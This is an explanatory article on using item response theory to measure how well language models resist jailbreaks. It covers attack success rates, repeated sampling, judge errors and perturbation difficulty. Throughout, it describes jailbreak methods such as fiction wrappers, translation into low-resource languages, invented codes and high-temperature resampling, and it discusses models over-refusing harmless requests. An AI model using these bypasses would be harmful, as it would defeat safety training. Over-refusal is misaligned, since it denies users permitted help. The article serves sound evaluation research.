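# Using item response theory to separate model robustness from attack difficulty in adversarial evaluations

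## What an attack success rate mixes together

An adversarial evaluation tests a language model by trying to make it do something its developer trained it to refuse. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, outside groups repeat them afterwards, and public rankings use the results. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis introduced one such ranking on December 1 in *Toward a safer future* (2026). Its index combines four public evaluations with a test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. The index also rewards answering harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refused everything would rank first.

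A tester starts from a *base request*, a plain statement of a harmful goal, such as getting help building a phishing website. The tester can send it unchanged or first apply a *perturbation*, which rewords, restyles, translates or disguises the request but keeps its harmful goal. A *jailbreak* is a perturbation that gets past a refusal. A *judge* then labels the model's response safe or unsafe. The judge may be a person, a second language model, or a short program that searches for refusal phrases. An *item* is one prompt together with its scoring rule, so the same request in two wordings gives two items. The *respondent* is the model, or the particular configuration of a model, that answers the items.

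The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of harmful goals that the evaluation counts as achieved. The name is slightly misleading because the denominator is usually the number of goals, not the number of attacks. If a tester sends fifty disguised versions of one request and only one works, many papers record one success out of one.

Two equally robust models can have very different attack success rates (ASRs) if one faces harder attacks. In an invented example, models A and B each fail 5% of easy attacks and 50% of hard ones. Model A faces 80 easy attacks and 20 hard ones and fails 4 and 10 of them, respectively, for an ASR of 14%. Model B faces 20 easy attacks and 80 hard ones and fails 1 and 40, for an ASR of 41%. Judged by ASR alone, B would seem about three times as easy to break.

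Giving both models the same hundred attacks would solve this problem, which is why benchmarks fix their prompts, but the prompts can still change from one report to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that the model reads while it works. The security company Gray Swan built the benchmark from attacks submitted to public competitions. Models that served as targets in those competitions tend to do worse on it, because contestants often tailored their attacks to them. Anthropic therefore dropped the older targeted models from its report, which made room for nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks. The systems being tested also changed. Safety classifiers now route some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and did so in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs. Attack success rates from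 this card and an earlier one therefore come from different attacks and differently configured systems.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain when two attack success rates (ASRs) can be meaningfully compared. They borrow a distinction from statistics between an estimate, the number a study produces, and an *estimand*, the underlying quantity it approximates. The estimand of an ASR depends on the criterion for success, the population of harmful goals the prompts are drawn from, and the conditions of the attack, including how many tries the attacker gets. A sound comparison needs what they call conceptual coherence, meaning that the two estimands are worth comparing, and measurement validity, meaning that each rate accurately measures its own estimand. Their argument applies only to rates, since a tester needs just one working attack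 to show that a weakness exists.

### One attempt or the best of many

Most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal on one occasion and a harmful answer on the next. A tester can score one response per request, or collect K responses and count the goal as achieved if any of them succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

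1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the attack success rate is 1% with one attempt and 98% with 392 attempts, even though the model is equally robust in both cases.

Huang and colleagues (2023) proposed an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the model's text-generation settings. For each request, they drew eight responses under each of 49 settings and picked the most harmful-looking of the 392. They reported an attack success rate of 89% on a Llama 2 chat model, compared with 31% for a rival method that searches for a string of characters to append to the request. But they drew only one response per request for the rival method. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

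They then reran the experiment on the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 chat, using the same 100 prompts and drawing 49 responses to each prompt under each setting. On the larger model, the one-attempt rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of words is), while the best-of-49 rate climbed as temperature rose. The spread of success probabilities across prompts had changed. Many prompts became somewhat less likely to succeed, while others moved from practically zero to slightly above it. Such a change can alter the best-of-49 rate without altering the one-attempt rate. For example, if two prompts in ten always succeed and eight never do, both rates are 20%. If instead all ten prompts succeed a fifth of the time, the one-attempt rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate exceeds 99.9%.

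In a further test, they sent 160 unmodified requests to the smaller model, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and got an ASR of 0.83. The requests came from Chu and colleagues' study of 17 jailbreak methods, which also allowed about 50 attempts. The best of those methods had reached 0.88 on this model, and most had stayed below 0.6. Repeating unmodified requests therefore worked nearly as well as the best jailbreak method, although the two studies used different judges.

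The 0.83 is probably too high. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) also sampled the same model repeatedly, using 50 other requests, 100 responses to each and a lower temperature of 0.8. The classifier used by Chouldechova and colleagues, which Huang's group released, counted 80% of the requests as successes. A language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was counted 50%, and an informal reading by hand gave about 42%. Some of the flagged outputs were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. Even 42% is far above the single-attempt result for these requests, which was zero under every judge in the study.

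How fast the rate grows with K depends on the prompts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) explains why the success rate averaged over many prompts improves slowly, with its negative logarithm falling as a power of K, even though each prompt's chance of failing all K attempts shrinks exponentially. Many prompts have a close to zero chance of success on one attempt, and they keep failing long after the others have succeeded. Two sets of prompts with the same one-attempt rate can therefore diverge at higher K, and converting a rate at one K into a rate at another requires knowing how the chance of success varies across prompts. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5 show the effect on a small scale. Its ASR was 0.4% at one attempt and 4.8% at fifteen, whereas fifteen independent attempts with an equal 0.4% chance each would have given about 5.8%.

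Attacks also come in variants, so "attack success rate" can refer to still more quantities. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran one attack, which hides the request in an invented code, in 36 configurations against Mistral-7B. The best configuration succeeded on 81% of 100 prompts and the average configuration on 16%, and at least one configuration succeeded on every prompt. The chance of success is closer to 16% for an attacker who must commit to one untested configuration, but a defender worried about an attacker who keeps trying configurations needs the 100% figure.

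The ranking of attacks can also depend on how many attempts each one gets. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on the model Vicuna, one using repeated rewriting and the other using nested fiction. The rewriting attack had the higher success rate, 64% to 32%, when it was allowed up to 25 responses per request and the fiction attack was allowed one. When each was allowed at most five, the fiction attack had the higher rate, 66% to 16%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five starting points to one, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.

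Organizations differ in how clearly they define the scores they publish. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* labels its scores for 54 models on chemical and biological misuse as the chance of a break within one attempt. VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents for models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and found that Anthropic gave prompt-injection results at several attempt counts, OpenAI gave a single score, and Google published no such result.

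### A judge that errs more often on one side

Suppose now that two studies agree on the number of attempts. The judge can still distort the comparison. Call its true-positive rate (TPR) the share of unsafe responses that it labels unsafe, and its false-positive rate (FPR) the share of safe responses that it wrongly labels unsafe. If a model's true chance of an unsafe response on one attempt is p, then

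expected ASR = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p).

In a hypothetical example, two models each give an unsafe response with probability p = 0.10, and the judge catches 90% of the unsafe responses from either model. The judge also wrongly flags 2% of the first model's safe responses and 15% of the second's, perhaps because the second model includes long discussions of the topic in its refusals. The first model's expected ASR is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 10.8%, and the second's is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 22.5%. The second model looks about twice as vulnerable, but 13.5 of its 22.5 percentage points come from safe responses.

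A judge that is equally accurate on two models can still make their attack success rates differ when the true rates are the same. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which both models have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the expected measured rates are 46% and 60%. On the first model, the judge more often misses successful attacks than counts failed ones as successes, while on the second it more often counts failed attacks as successes.

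False positives matter most when true successes are rare. With p = 0.01 and a false-positive rate of 2%, the formula gives 2.9%, and more than two thirds of that comes from false positives. Leading models are now in this range. For example, Gray Swan reports a rate of 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on its test of chemical misuse. To measure a rate that low, a judge needs a false-positive rate well below it.

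Judge errors matter more when each goal is scored by the best of K attempts, because every extra response is another chance for a false positive. If a model never gave a harmful answer, a judge with a 2% false-positive rate would still count about 64% of attack goals as achieved after 50 attempts at each, assuming the errors were independent.

There is good evidence that judges err unevenly across kinds of attack. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and tested three models. A keyword check, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, recorded 144 successes in 150 cases, while the language-model judge recorded 4. The researchers read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The keyword check had a severe false-positive problem,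 which was worst for this kind of perturbation.

The choice of judge can also reverse the order of models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from Andriushchenko and colleagues in which an attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a judge built on ChatGPT.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked four automated judges against 6,642 human labels, covering five attacks and four models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, one widely used judge was right 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to undisguised requests and 58% of the time on those of a larger Gemma model. In the comparison that the paper highlights, an attack that samples many randomly altered prompts had the highest ASR before correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards. The accuracy figures describe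 performance on difficult cases and understate accuracy over a whole evaluation, because the human labellers saw only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The variation between attacks and between models is more informative here than the accuracy figures themselves.

A partial remedy is to have people label a sample of responses for each model and each attack, estimate the two error rates separately, and solve the formula for p:

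p = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the second model above, (0.225 − 0.15) / (0.9 − 0.15) recovers the true rate of 0.10. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting judge performance broken down this way, and note that jailbreak studies rarely do.

### Requests that are not harmful

The formula assumes that answering the request would be a safety failure. That is often doubtful for the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues. Their study reported one-attempt success rates without any jailbreak of 31% to 52%, depending on the model, and 80% to 94% in some categories. Either the models were very unsafe or many of the requests were innocuous. One request in the adult-content category was for tips on using adult dating apps.

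Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in the category of political activities with the OpenAI usage policy that was probably in force at the time. They judged that complying would clearly break the policy for one request, be borderline for seven and be clearly acceptable for two. Several requests ask whether the model *can* do something, such as write campaign material, without naming a campaign, and a model that says yes and asks for details has not yet done it. Others might classify the seven borderline requests differently, but these ten requests cannot support the claim by Chu and colleagues, who cited an ASR above 80% in this category as evidence that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 readily break the rules on politics.

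Even well-chosen requests differ in difficulty, and an ASR does not correct for this. Chouldechova and colleagues note that when risk categories are compared, a model may in effect face an easy test on adult content and a hard one on hate speech. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on adversarial testing, connects the problem to item response theory, which treats the chance of a safe response as depending on the gap between a model's robustness and an item's difficulty. Can robustness and difficulty be estimated separately, so that models A and B get the same score despite facing different attacks? And can the same responses show which perturbations measure robustness and which only confuse the judge or produce harmless requests?

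## How item response models separate robustness from difficulty

Georg Rasch, Frederic Lord and others developed item response theory for educational testing in the 1950s and 1960s. It lets examiners place pupils who sat different tests on one scale, and admissions tests such as the GRE use it. To apply it to attacks, researchers treat the language model as the pupil and a safe response as a correct answer.

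### Robustness and difficulty on one scale

The simplest item response model is the *Rasch model*, also known as the one-parameter logistic model or 1PL. Each language model has a robustness θ, each item has a difficulty b, and the chance of a safe response depends only on the gap between them:

P(safe) = σ(θ − b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives a 50% probability of a safe response, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%, while a gap of −1 gives 27%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds of a safe response, measured in *logits*, so each extra logit multiplies those odds by e, about 2.7.

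This is enough to correct the comparison of models A and B, whose attack success rates differed (14% and 41%) because B faced more of the hard attacks. Suppose earlier tests had put the easy attacks at b = −2.94 and the hard ones at b = 0. A model with θ = 0 should then respond safely to 95% of the easy attacks and 50% of the hard ones. That makes 86 safe responses on A's mix of attacks and 59 on B's, which match the two models' actual counts, so both receive the estimate θ = 0.

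Usually nobody knows the difficulties beforehand. The evaluator has only a table with a row for each language model, a column for each item, and a 1 or 0 in each cell for a safe or unsafe response. Software searches for the values of θ and b that make this table most probable. A simple comparison shows why the two can come apart. Take two items with difficulties b₁ and b₂, and look only at the models that answered exactly one of them safely. If the responses are independent once θ is fixed, the odds that the safe response was to item 1 are

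e^(θ − b₁) / e^(θ − b₂) = e^(b₂ − b₁).

If item 2 is 2.5 logits harder than item 1, then for every model that handles only item 2 safely, about twelve will handle only item 1 safely. This ratio is the same whether the models tested are strong or weak, because robustness cancels out.

Only differences on this scale have meaning, because adding the same number to every θ and every b changes no gap and so no probability. The zero point is therefore a convention. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) sets it at the average difficulty of the questions. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, set it at the average robustness of nine reference models, so a robustness of 1 on their scale means one logit above the average of those nine. Scales fitted to two tables with no models and no items in common cannot be compared without further assumptions.

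### The same disguise against three models

Suppose a plain request has difficulty b = −2, and wrapping it in a story adds 2.5 logits, raising it to b = 0.5. Three models of different robustness receive both versions.

| | Safe, plain request | Safe, disguised request | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C (θ = 1) | 95% | 62% | 33 points |
| Model D (θ = 0) | 88% | 38% | 50 points |
| Model E (θ = 4) | 99.8% | 97% | 3 points |

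The disguise is equally effective against all three models on the odds scale, dividing each model's odds of a safe response by about 12. The drops in percentage points differ because the models start from different places on the curve, which is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. Raw drops therefore don't measure how well models resist a perturbation. In this example, comparing them would wrongly suggest that D is especially vulnerable to stories and that E has learned to recognize the disguise.

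The flat end of the curve also causes a practical problem because many current models fall there. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted an item response model to six safety benchmarks. On one of them, a set of 1,000 adversarial dialogues from Anthropic, 67 of 77 models answered more than 95% of the items safely, yet their estimated robustness ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The paper presents this as extra resolution among the safest models, but it rests on very few responses. A safety score of 0.999 on 1,000 items means one unsafe response. If the items were all equally difficult, a second unsafe response would lower the estimate by about 0.7 logits, and one mistake by the judge would be enough to cause that drop.

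### Discrimination and the floor

Spagliardi and colleagues used the *two-parameter logistic model* (2PL), which adds a discrimination a to each item:

P(safe) = σ(a(θ − b)).

A higher a makes the curve steeper, so the item separates models just above its difficulty more sharply from those just below. For example, suppose a steep disguise has a = 2 and b = 0.5, and a shallow one has a = 0.5 and b = 0. Model C answers safely 73% of the time under the steep disguise and 62% under the shallow one. For model D, the figures are 27% and 50%. The shallow disguise is therefore the better attack on C and the steep one is the better attack on D, so which disguise is harder depends on the model.

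Discrimination also changes how responses count towards the estimate of θ. Under the Rasch model, when all models answer the same items, only the number of safe responses matters. Under the 2PL, each safe response counts in proportion to its item's a, so one on the steep disguise counts four times as much as one on the shallow disguise. The unit of the scale is also arbitrary under the 2PL. As *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes, dividing every θ and b by the same number and multiplying every a by it leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

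The *three-parameter model* (3PL) adds a floor c below which the chance cannot fall:

P(safe) = c + (1 − c) σ(a(θ − b)).

In exams, the floor c accounts for guessing, so a question with four options has a floor near 25%. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) uses c the same way for language models answering knowledge questions. An attack offers no options to guess from, but the judge's errors can create a floor. If the judge misses 10% of unsafe responses, a model that complies with everything will still appear safe 10% of the time. If the judge wrongly flags some safe responses, it creates a ceiling below 100%, which requires a fourth parameter to model.

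Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested the floor and the ceiling on eight benchmarks. The ceiling did not help on any of them. The floor improved the fit enough to justify its extra parameters only on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and only by the less strict of their two criteria. They suggest that a lenient judge may be the reason.

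### Writing the perturbation into the equation

So far each item has had a single difficulty. An item made from a base request and a perturbation has parts, and the difficulty can be split accordingly:

b = β + γ + τ.

Here β is the difficulty of the base request, γ is the shift that the perturbation adds on average, and τ is the interaction, meaning whatever this request in this perturbation adds beyond the sum of the two. One more term, δ, describes a particular model's response to a particular perturbation. The log-odds of a safe response become

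(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ).

If model C has δ = −1.5 for the story disguise, its chance of a safe response falls from 62% to 27%. That is below model D's 38%, even though D is generally less robust.

Splitting difficulty this way goes back to the psychologist Gerhard Fischer's *linear logistic test model* of 1973, which replaced the separate difficulty of each item with a weighted sum of the item's properties. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that the model is restricted to one set of weights for all respondents and one ability per respondent. *The Computational Assessment Stack* (2026) traces this approach from Fischer to the *explanatory item response models* of Paul De Boeck and Mark Wilson (2004), which can also include properties of the respondents.

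Following Fischer's approach, an evaluator would start with β + γ alone. Fifty requests, each in a plain version and under twenty perturbations, make 1,050 items, but the additive model describes their difficulties with 70 numbers. It also predicts the difficulty of untested combinations. The evaluator would then add a τ only for combinations where the predictions fail.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses all of these terms and a discrimination parameter for each request. The perturbation is translation, and English is the plain version, with γ, τ and δ fixed at zero.

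It would be convenient if one of the terms collected the artifacts and left the others clean, but every term can contain both:

- A high β may belong to a request that models really find hard to refuse. It may also belong to one that nobody needs to refuse, such as the request for tips on adult dating apps. Every model answers that one, so it looks like an extremely difficult item.
- A high γ may show that a perturbation weakens refusals in general. It may also come from the judge. The errors of the keyword check on Zulu and similar languages, for example, would have shown up as a large γ.
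- A high τ may mark a request that a certain disguise hides especially well, or one that a translator got wrong. A low τ can come from a disguise so thorough that the harmful request is no longer in it.
- A negative δ may reflect a gap in one model's safety training, or a judge that misreads that model's style of refusal under that perturbation.

The responses also don't determine how to divide the total among the terms. If a perturbation makes every model less safe by the same amount, an evaluator can describe it as a harder item (a higher γ) or as a weakness that all the models share (a lower δ for each), and both descriptions predict the same responses. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study of cultural knowledge in different languages, uses the second description. It assumes that a question is equally difficult in every language and gives each model a separate ability in each one. Difficulty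 then cancels out of the difference between a model's log-odds on two versions of a question. The drawback is that a bad translation counts as a weakness of the model.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, found a similar ambiguity in ordinary rewording. They added a perturbation term to several theories of ability, including item response theory, and showed that ability cannot be determined unless the effects of natural rewordings average to zero. That assumption is doubtful even for ordinary benchmarks, because most have one wording per question, all written by the same people. It fails for attacks, because attackers choose perturbations that lower safety. An evaluator of attacks therefore needs a baseline, usually the plain request, and θ then means robustness relative to that baseline.

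### The dispute over equal discrimination

Under the Rasch model, C is one logit more robust than D on every item. Any selection of items should therefore give the same difference between C and D, apart from chance, and any selection of models should give the same difference in difficulty between two items. Rasch called this property *specific objectivity* and considered it a requirement for measurement. The 2PL lacks this property because the difference between C and D depends on the item. They differ by two logits on the steep disguise and by half a logit on the shallow one.

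When data do not fit the model, Rasch's followers look for a fault in the test, while other psychometricians tend to add a parameter. The stricter Rasch approach can be useful for finding defective prompts, because an item with an odd slope stands out as one to inspect. The 2PL would give that item its own slope, a, and keep it in the test.

Wang and colleagues keep the Rasch model because of specific objectivity. Their method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, generates new attacks and adds them to an existing scale, which is easier to justify if difficulties do not depend on which models were used to set the scale. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reject the Rasch model because it fits badly. They analyzed responses from up to 192 language models using likelihood-ratio tests, which check whether a more flexible model's better fit could be due to chance. The tests ruled out equal discrimination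 on all eight benchmarks.

Their other fit statistics are more mixed. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) both reward fit and penalize extra parameters, but BIC's penalty is larger, about 5 points per parameter here against 2. The 2PL had the better AIC on all eight benchmarks, while the Rasch model had the better BIC on seven. On OR-Bench-Hard, a test of over-refusal with 1,318 items, the 2PL was ahead by 787 points on AIC and the Rasch model by 3,319 on BIC. This disagreement comes entirely from the different penalties for the 2PL's roughly 1,300 extra discrimination parameters.

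Fonseca Rivera and colleagues discount the BIC result because the estimated discriminations within each benchmark differ by roughly a factor of ten, but noise can also produce such a spread. When they split the models into two halves and fitted each half separately, the 25 most discriminating items in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other half on AdvBench, and 38% on HarmBench. Pulling extreme estimates towards typical values raised these figures to 68% and 76%, but it would raise them even if all the items discriminated equally. The likelihood-ratio tests are better evidence that real differences exist, though the size of those differences for any one attack is much less certain.

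Zhang and colleagues also chose the 2PL, based on AIC and BIC. But the choice seems to matter little for ranking models that all answered the same items. The Rasch model ranks them by their number of safe responses, and the 2PL estimates of Spagliardi and colleagues gave nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97 on every benchmark.

Wang and colleagues instead tested how well each item response model predicts unseen responses. They hid a tenth of the cells in their table, fitted the models to the rest and predicted the hidden cells. The Rasch model predicted best in three of four categories, although the 2PL had the better BIC in all four. In the fourth category, refusal of harmful requests, which matters most here, the 3PL predicted best and the 2PL did slightly worse than the Rasch model. Together with the HarmBench result, this hints that attack evaluations need a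 floor more than they need separate slopes, but the evidence is weak because this test used only nine language models and a single random choice of hidden cells.

The choice of whether to assume equal discrimination matters more for perturbations than for rankings. Between the plain request and the steep disguise, model C drops two logits and model D drops three. An analyst who assumes equal discrimination will attribute the extra logit to D's specific weakness to that disguise, a negative δ, although only the item's slope has changed. The analyst can't distinguish these explanations with two models, but can with many, because a steep item should cause larger drops in all the less robust models, while a specific weakness can appear in a model at any level of robustness.

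### What the probability refers to

If the curve gives model C a 62% chance of answering the disguised request safely, C may refuse 62 times in 100 when a tester sends the same prompt repeatedly. Or C may refuse 62 out of 100 different prompts of this difficulty and give the same answer to each every time. An attacker who sends the same prompt five times would succeed at least once 91% of the time in the first case and 38% in the second, where repeating the prompt doesn't change the answer.

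The survey *Item Response Theory* (2021) describes two interpretations of the model's probabilities, which the statistician Paul Holland set out in 1990. In the first, which Rasch held, each respondent's behavior is random and θ is a fixed unknown. In the second, respondents are random draws from a population, and a probability of 62% means that 62% of those with the same θ would answer correctly. Psychometricians have rarely been able to settle by experiment which is right, because people remember questions they have already answered. The survey favors the population view as the more widely accepted, but that view suits language models less well, since many are versions of one another and none were randomly sampled from a population.

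A language model in a fresh session does not remember the last one, so testers can repeat the same prompt. Stanford AIMS Lab accordingly equates the response probability with a prompt's success rate under repeated sampling. Wang and colleagues collected 40 responses from each model to each item, Zhang and colleagues collected ten, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one, at temperature zero, where little randomness remains. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues later repeated some collections with a stable judge, a typical model's label changed on 2.8% of items. Their curves therefore mostly describe how responses vary across items and models, and the probabilities are unsuitable for the formula for K attempts. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) also fits the 2PL to the probabilities that models assign to their answers, which suits one-word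 answers better than long replies that need a judge.

Repeated sampling also reveals misfit that can be missed with one response per cell. Suppose the Rasch model predicts a 50% chance of a safe response and the true chance is 80%. With one response, the squared error equals the value expected by chance, whether the response is safe or unsafe, so the misfit can't be detected. With 40 responses, the expected squared error is about 15 times the chance value. Wang and colleagues found misfit on their instruction-following items using 40 responses per cell. When they scored the fit as if each cell held one response, the average ratio of squared error to its chance value was 1.01, which looks like a perfect fit.

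In the test with hidden cells, the Rasch predictions for harmful requests missed the observed rates by about 25 percentage points (root mean square), though sampling error with 40 responses should be at most 8 points. The 2PL and 3PL missed by the same amount. These items were selected partly because they were borderline for at least one model, and large errors are easiest to make on borderline items. Still, because changing the shape of the curve did not help, the excess error probably comes from how particular models respond to particular items.

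*Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) observes that in both the Rasch model and the 2PL, a model with a higher θ has a better chance on every item. Neither can therefore represent a model that is stronger overall but weaker on a particular item. The paper instead places models and items in a shared space, where the distance between a model and an item changes the log-odds. The term δ does something similar, but only for whole perturbations, so it captures a model's weakness to stories in general but not to one particular story.

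### A theory of ability, not only a faster test

Much of the interest in item response theory comes from its potential to save money, since a few well-chosen items can stand in for a whole benchmark. Jo and Wilson object that this makes the theory sound like a more efficient way to get the same number. An average score treats ability as average performance on a set of questions, whereas item response theory treats it as an unobserved quantity that produces the responses according to a specified formula. Under the two-parameter logistic (2PL) model, two AI models with equal accuracy can differ in estimated ability if their errors fall on items with different discriminations.

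In Jo and Wilson's experiment with seven open models and eight language tasks, the two approaches mostly ranked the models alike. But one Qwen model that was equally accurate on two of the tasks received a lower ability estimate on the one with easier questions. Jo and Wilson do not claim that either the accuracy or the ability estimate is wrong, but they want evaluators to state which theory they have adopted and check whether their conclusions hold under another. One alternative theory treats ability as a list of separate skills, and a respondent must have every skill an item requires. This may suit disguised attacks, because a model plausibly has to both recognize the harmful request and decline it, and strength in one skill cannot make up for lacking the other.

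The objection is especially strong in safety work because, in an item response model, an attack that works on every model tested provides no information about which ones are more robust. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed every item on which all models behaved alike, which is standard practice and makes sense for estimating θ. That step would also remove a jailbreak that broke every model in the table, leaving the robustness estimates the same as if the jailbreak had never existed.

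## Unidimensionality: whether safety is one trait

An item response model with a single θ assumes *unidimensionality*, meaning that one latent trait accounts for the systematic differences between language models. Taken strictly, this requires any two models with the same θ to have the same chance of a safe response on every item. Few tests meet that standard. A mathematics exam with word problems, for instance, also measures reading a little. In the late 1980s the statistician William Stout proposed a looser standard, *essential unidimensionality*, which allows minor traits if one trait dominates and the effects of the others average out over a long test.

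A second strong trait would make θ depend on the choice of items. Suppose resisting plain harmful requests and resisting disguised ones are unrelated traits. Model F has a robustness of 2 against plain requests and 0 against disguised ones, model G has the reverse, and every item has a difficulty of 0. F responds safely to 88% of plain requests and 50% of disguised ones. On a test with 80 plain requests and 20 disguised ones, F gives about 80 safe responses and G about 58, so a one-trait Rasch model gives θ estimates of 1.4 for F and 0.3 for G. The estimates swap on a test with 20 plain requests and 80 disguised ones.

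Each θ here is a weighted mix of two traits, and whoever picks the items sets the weights, usually without meaning to. Item response theory could correct the comparison of models A and B, which faced different shares of easy and hard attacks, because all the attacks measured the same trait. It cannot correct the comparison of F and G, even if the evaluator knows every difficulty exactly.

### How to count traits

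*Factor analysis* starts from the correlations between scores. If a single trait produces all of them, the correlation between any two scores is the product of their *loadings*, where a score's loading is its correlation with the trait. Two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should then correlate at 0.72. When no set of loadings reproduces the observed correlations, the analyst adds a second factor, then a third if needed.

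Extra factors always improve the fit, so the analyst needs a rule for when to stop adding them. Each factor has an eigenvalue, computed from the correlation table, that measures how much variation it captures. *Parallel analysis*, which the psychologist John Horn introduced in 1965, keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds those from random data of the same size. Analysts can also check fit indices. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures how badly the factors reproduce the correlations, and analysts usually want it below 0.06. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures the improvement over assuming no correlations at all, and they usually want it to be at least 0.95.

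Multidimensional item response theory works on the individual responses instead. It gives each language model several traits and each item a separate discrimination for each trait:

P(safe) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + d),

where d is the item's easiness. An analyst can fit this with one, two or more traits and compare how much probability each version assigns to responses that it did not see during fitting. The comparison uses the natural logarithm of that probability, in units called nats, so a gain of one nat multiplies the probability of the hidden responses by about 2.7.

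### Three factors in eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied both approaches to their 192 language models and eight benchmarks, with 5,255 items in total. Five of the benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests: AdvBench, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Do-Not-Answer and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, which tests robustness to changes of style. The other three test over-refusal (OR-Bench-Hard), truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and what the researchers call contextual harm (Health-ORSC). Higher scores are always better by the benchmark's own standard, so a model scores high on OR-Bench-Hard by answering harmless requests.

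They fitted a two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, which gave every language model eight ability estimates. They then ran the factor analysis on the estimates for the 134 language models that had a valid score on every retained item. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Two factors explained 69% with a CFI of 0.88, and three explained 77% with a CFI of 0.97. The RMSEA stayed above 0.06 throughout, a known problem when there are so few scores to analyze. Parallel analysis supported either two or three factors, depending on the version used.

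The researchers named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

- **Refusal strictness** has HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark at one end and OR-Bench-Hard at the other. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, and both correlate with OR-Bench-Hard at between −0.67 and −0.77. Models that refuse more harmful requests thus tend to refuse more harmless ones too.
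- **Truthfulness** combines TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer and is almost unrelated to strictness (a correlation of 0.01).
- **Contextual harm** combines AdvBench with Health-ORSC and correlates with strictness at 0.65.

There is reason to doubt the contextual harm factor, which rests on two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC. Model abilities on the two correlate at only 0.58, and AdvBench consists of blunt harmful requests with little context. They are also the only two of the eight benchmarks that the researchers scored by matching text strings, so the factor could come partly from the scoring method. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that the factor names summarize patterns of loadings and are not necessarily validated constructs, and that they cannot tell from their data whether there are two dimensions or three.

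They also fitted multidimensional models to the responses of the 134 models to 5,055 items, and tested them on language models left out of the fitting. A second dimension improved the held-out log-likelihood by 14,718 nats, a third by a further 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286. BIC was best at two dimensions. The gains are large because they are summed over about 677,000 responses. The geometric mean probability assigned to each observed response rises only from 66.0% with one dimension to 67.4% with two and 68.1% with three. The evidence against a single dimension is very strong, but one dimension predicts individual responses nearly as well as two or three.

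The bigger problem is what the single dimension represents. In the one-dimensional fit, the average loading was +0.92 for HarmBench, +0.90 for SORRY-Bench and −0.64 for OR-Bench-Hard, so the best one-number summary of this safety suite goes up when a model refuses harmless requests.

Averaging benchmark scores that point in opposite directions makes them partly cancel. When the researchers averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard without reversing any of them, 25 well-chosen items recovered the resulting model ranking with a correlation of 0.79. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard raised the correlation to 0.96. The reversed average measures strictness more consistently, but it gives models credit for over-refusal. An evaluator who wants to penalize over-refusal has to score it separately or defend a particular trade-off between it and refusing harmful requests.

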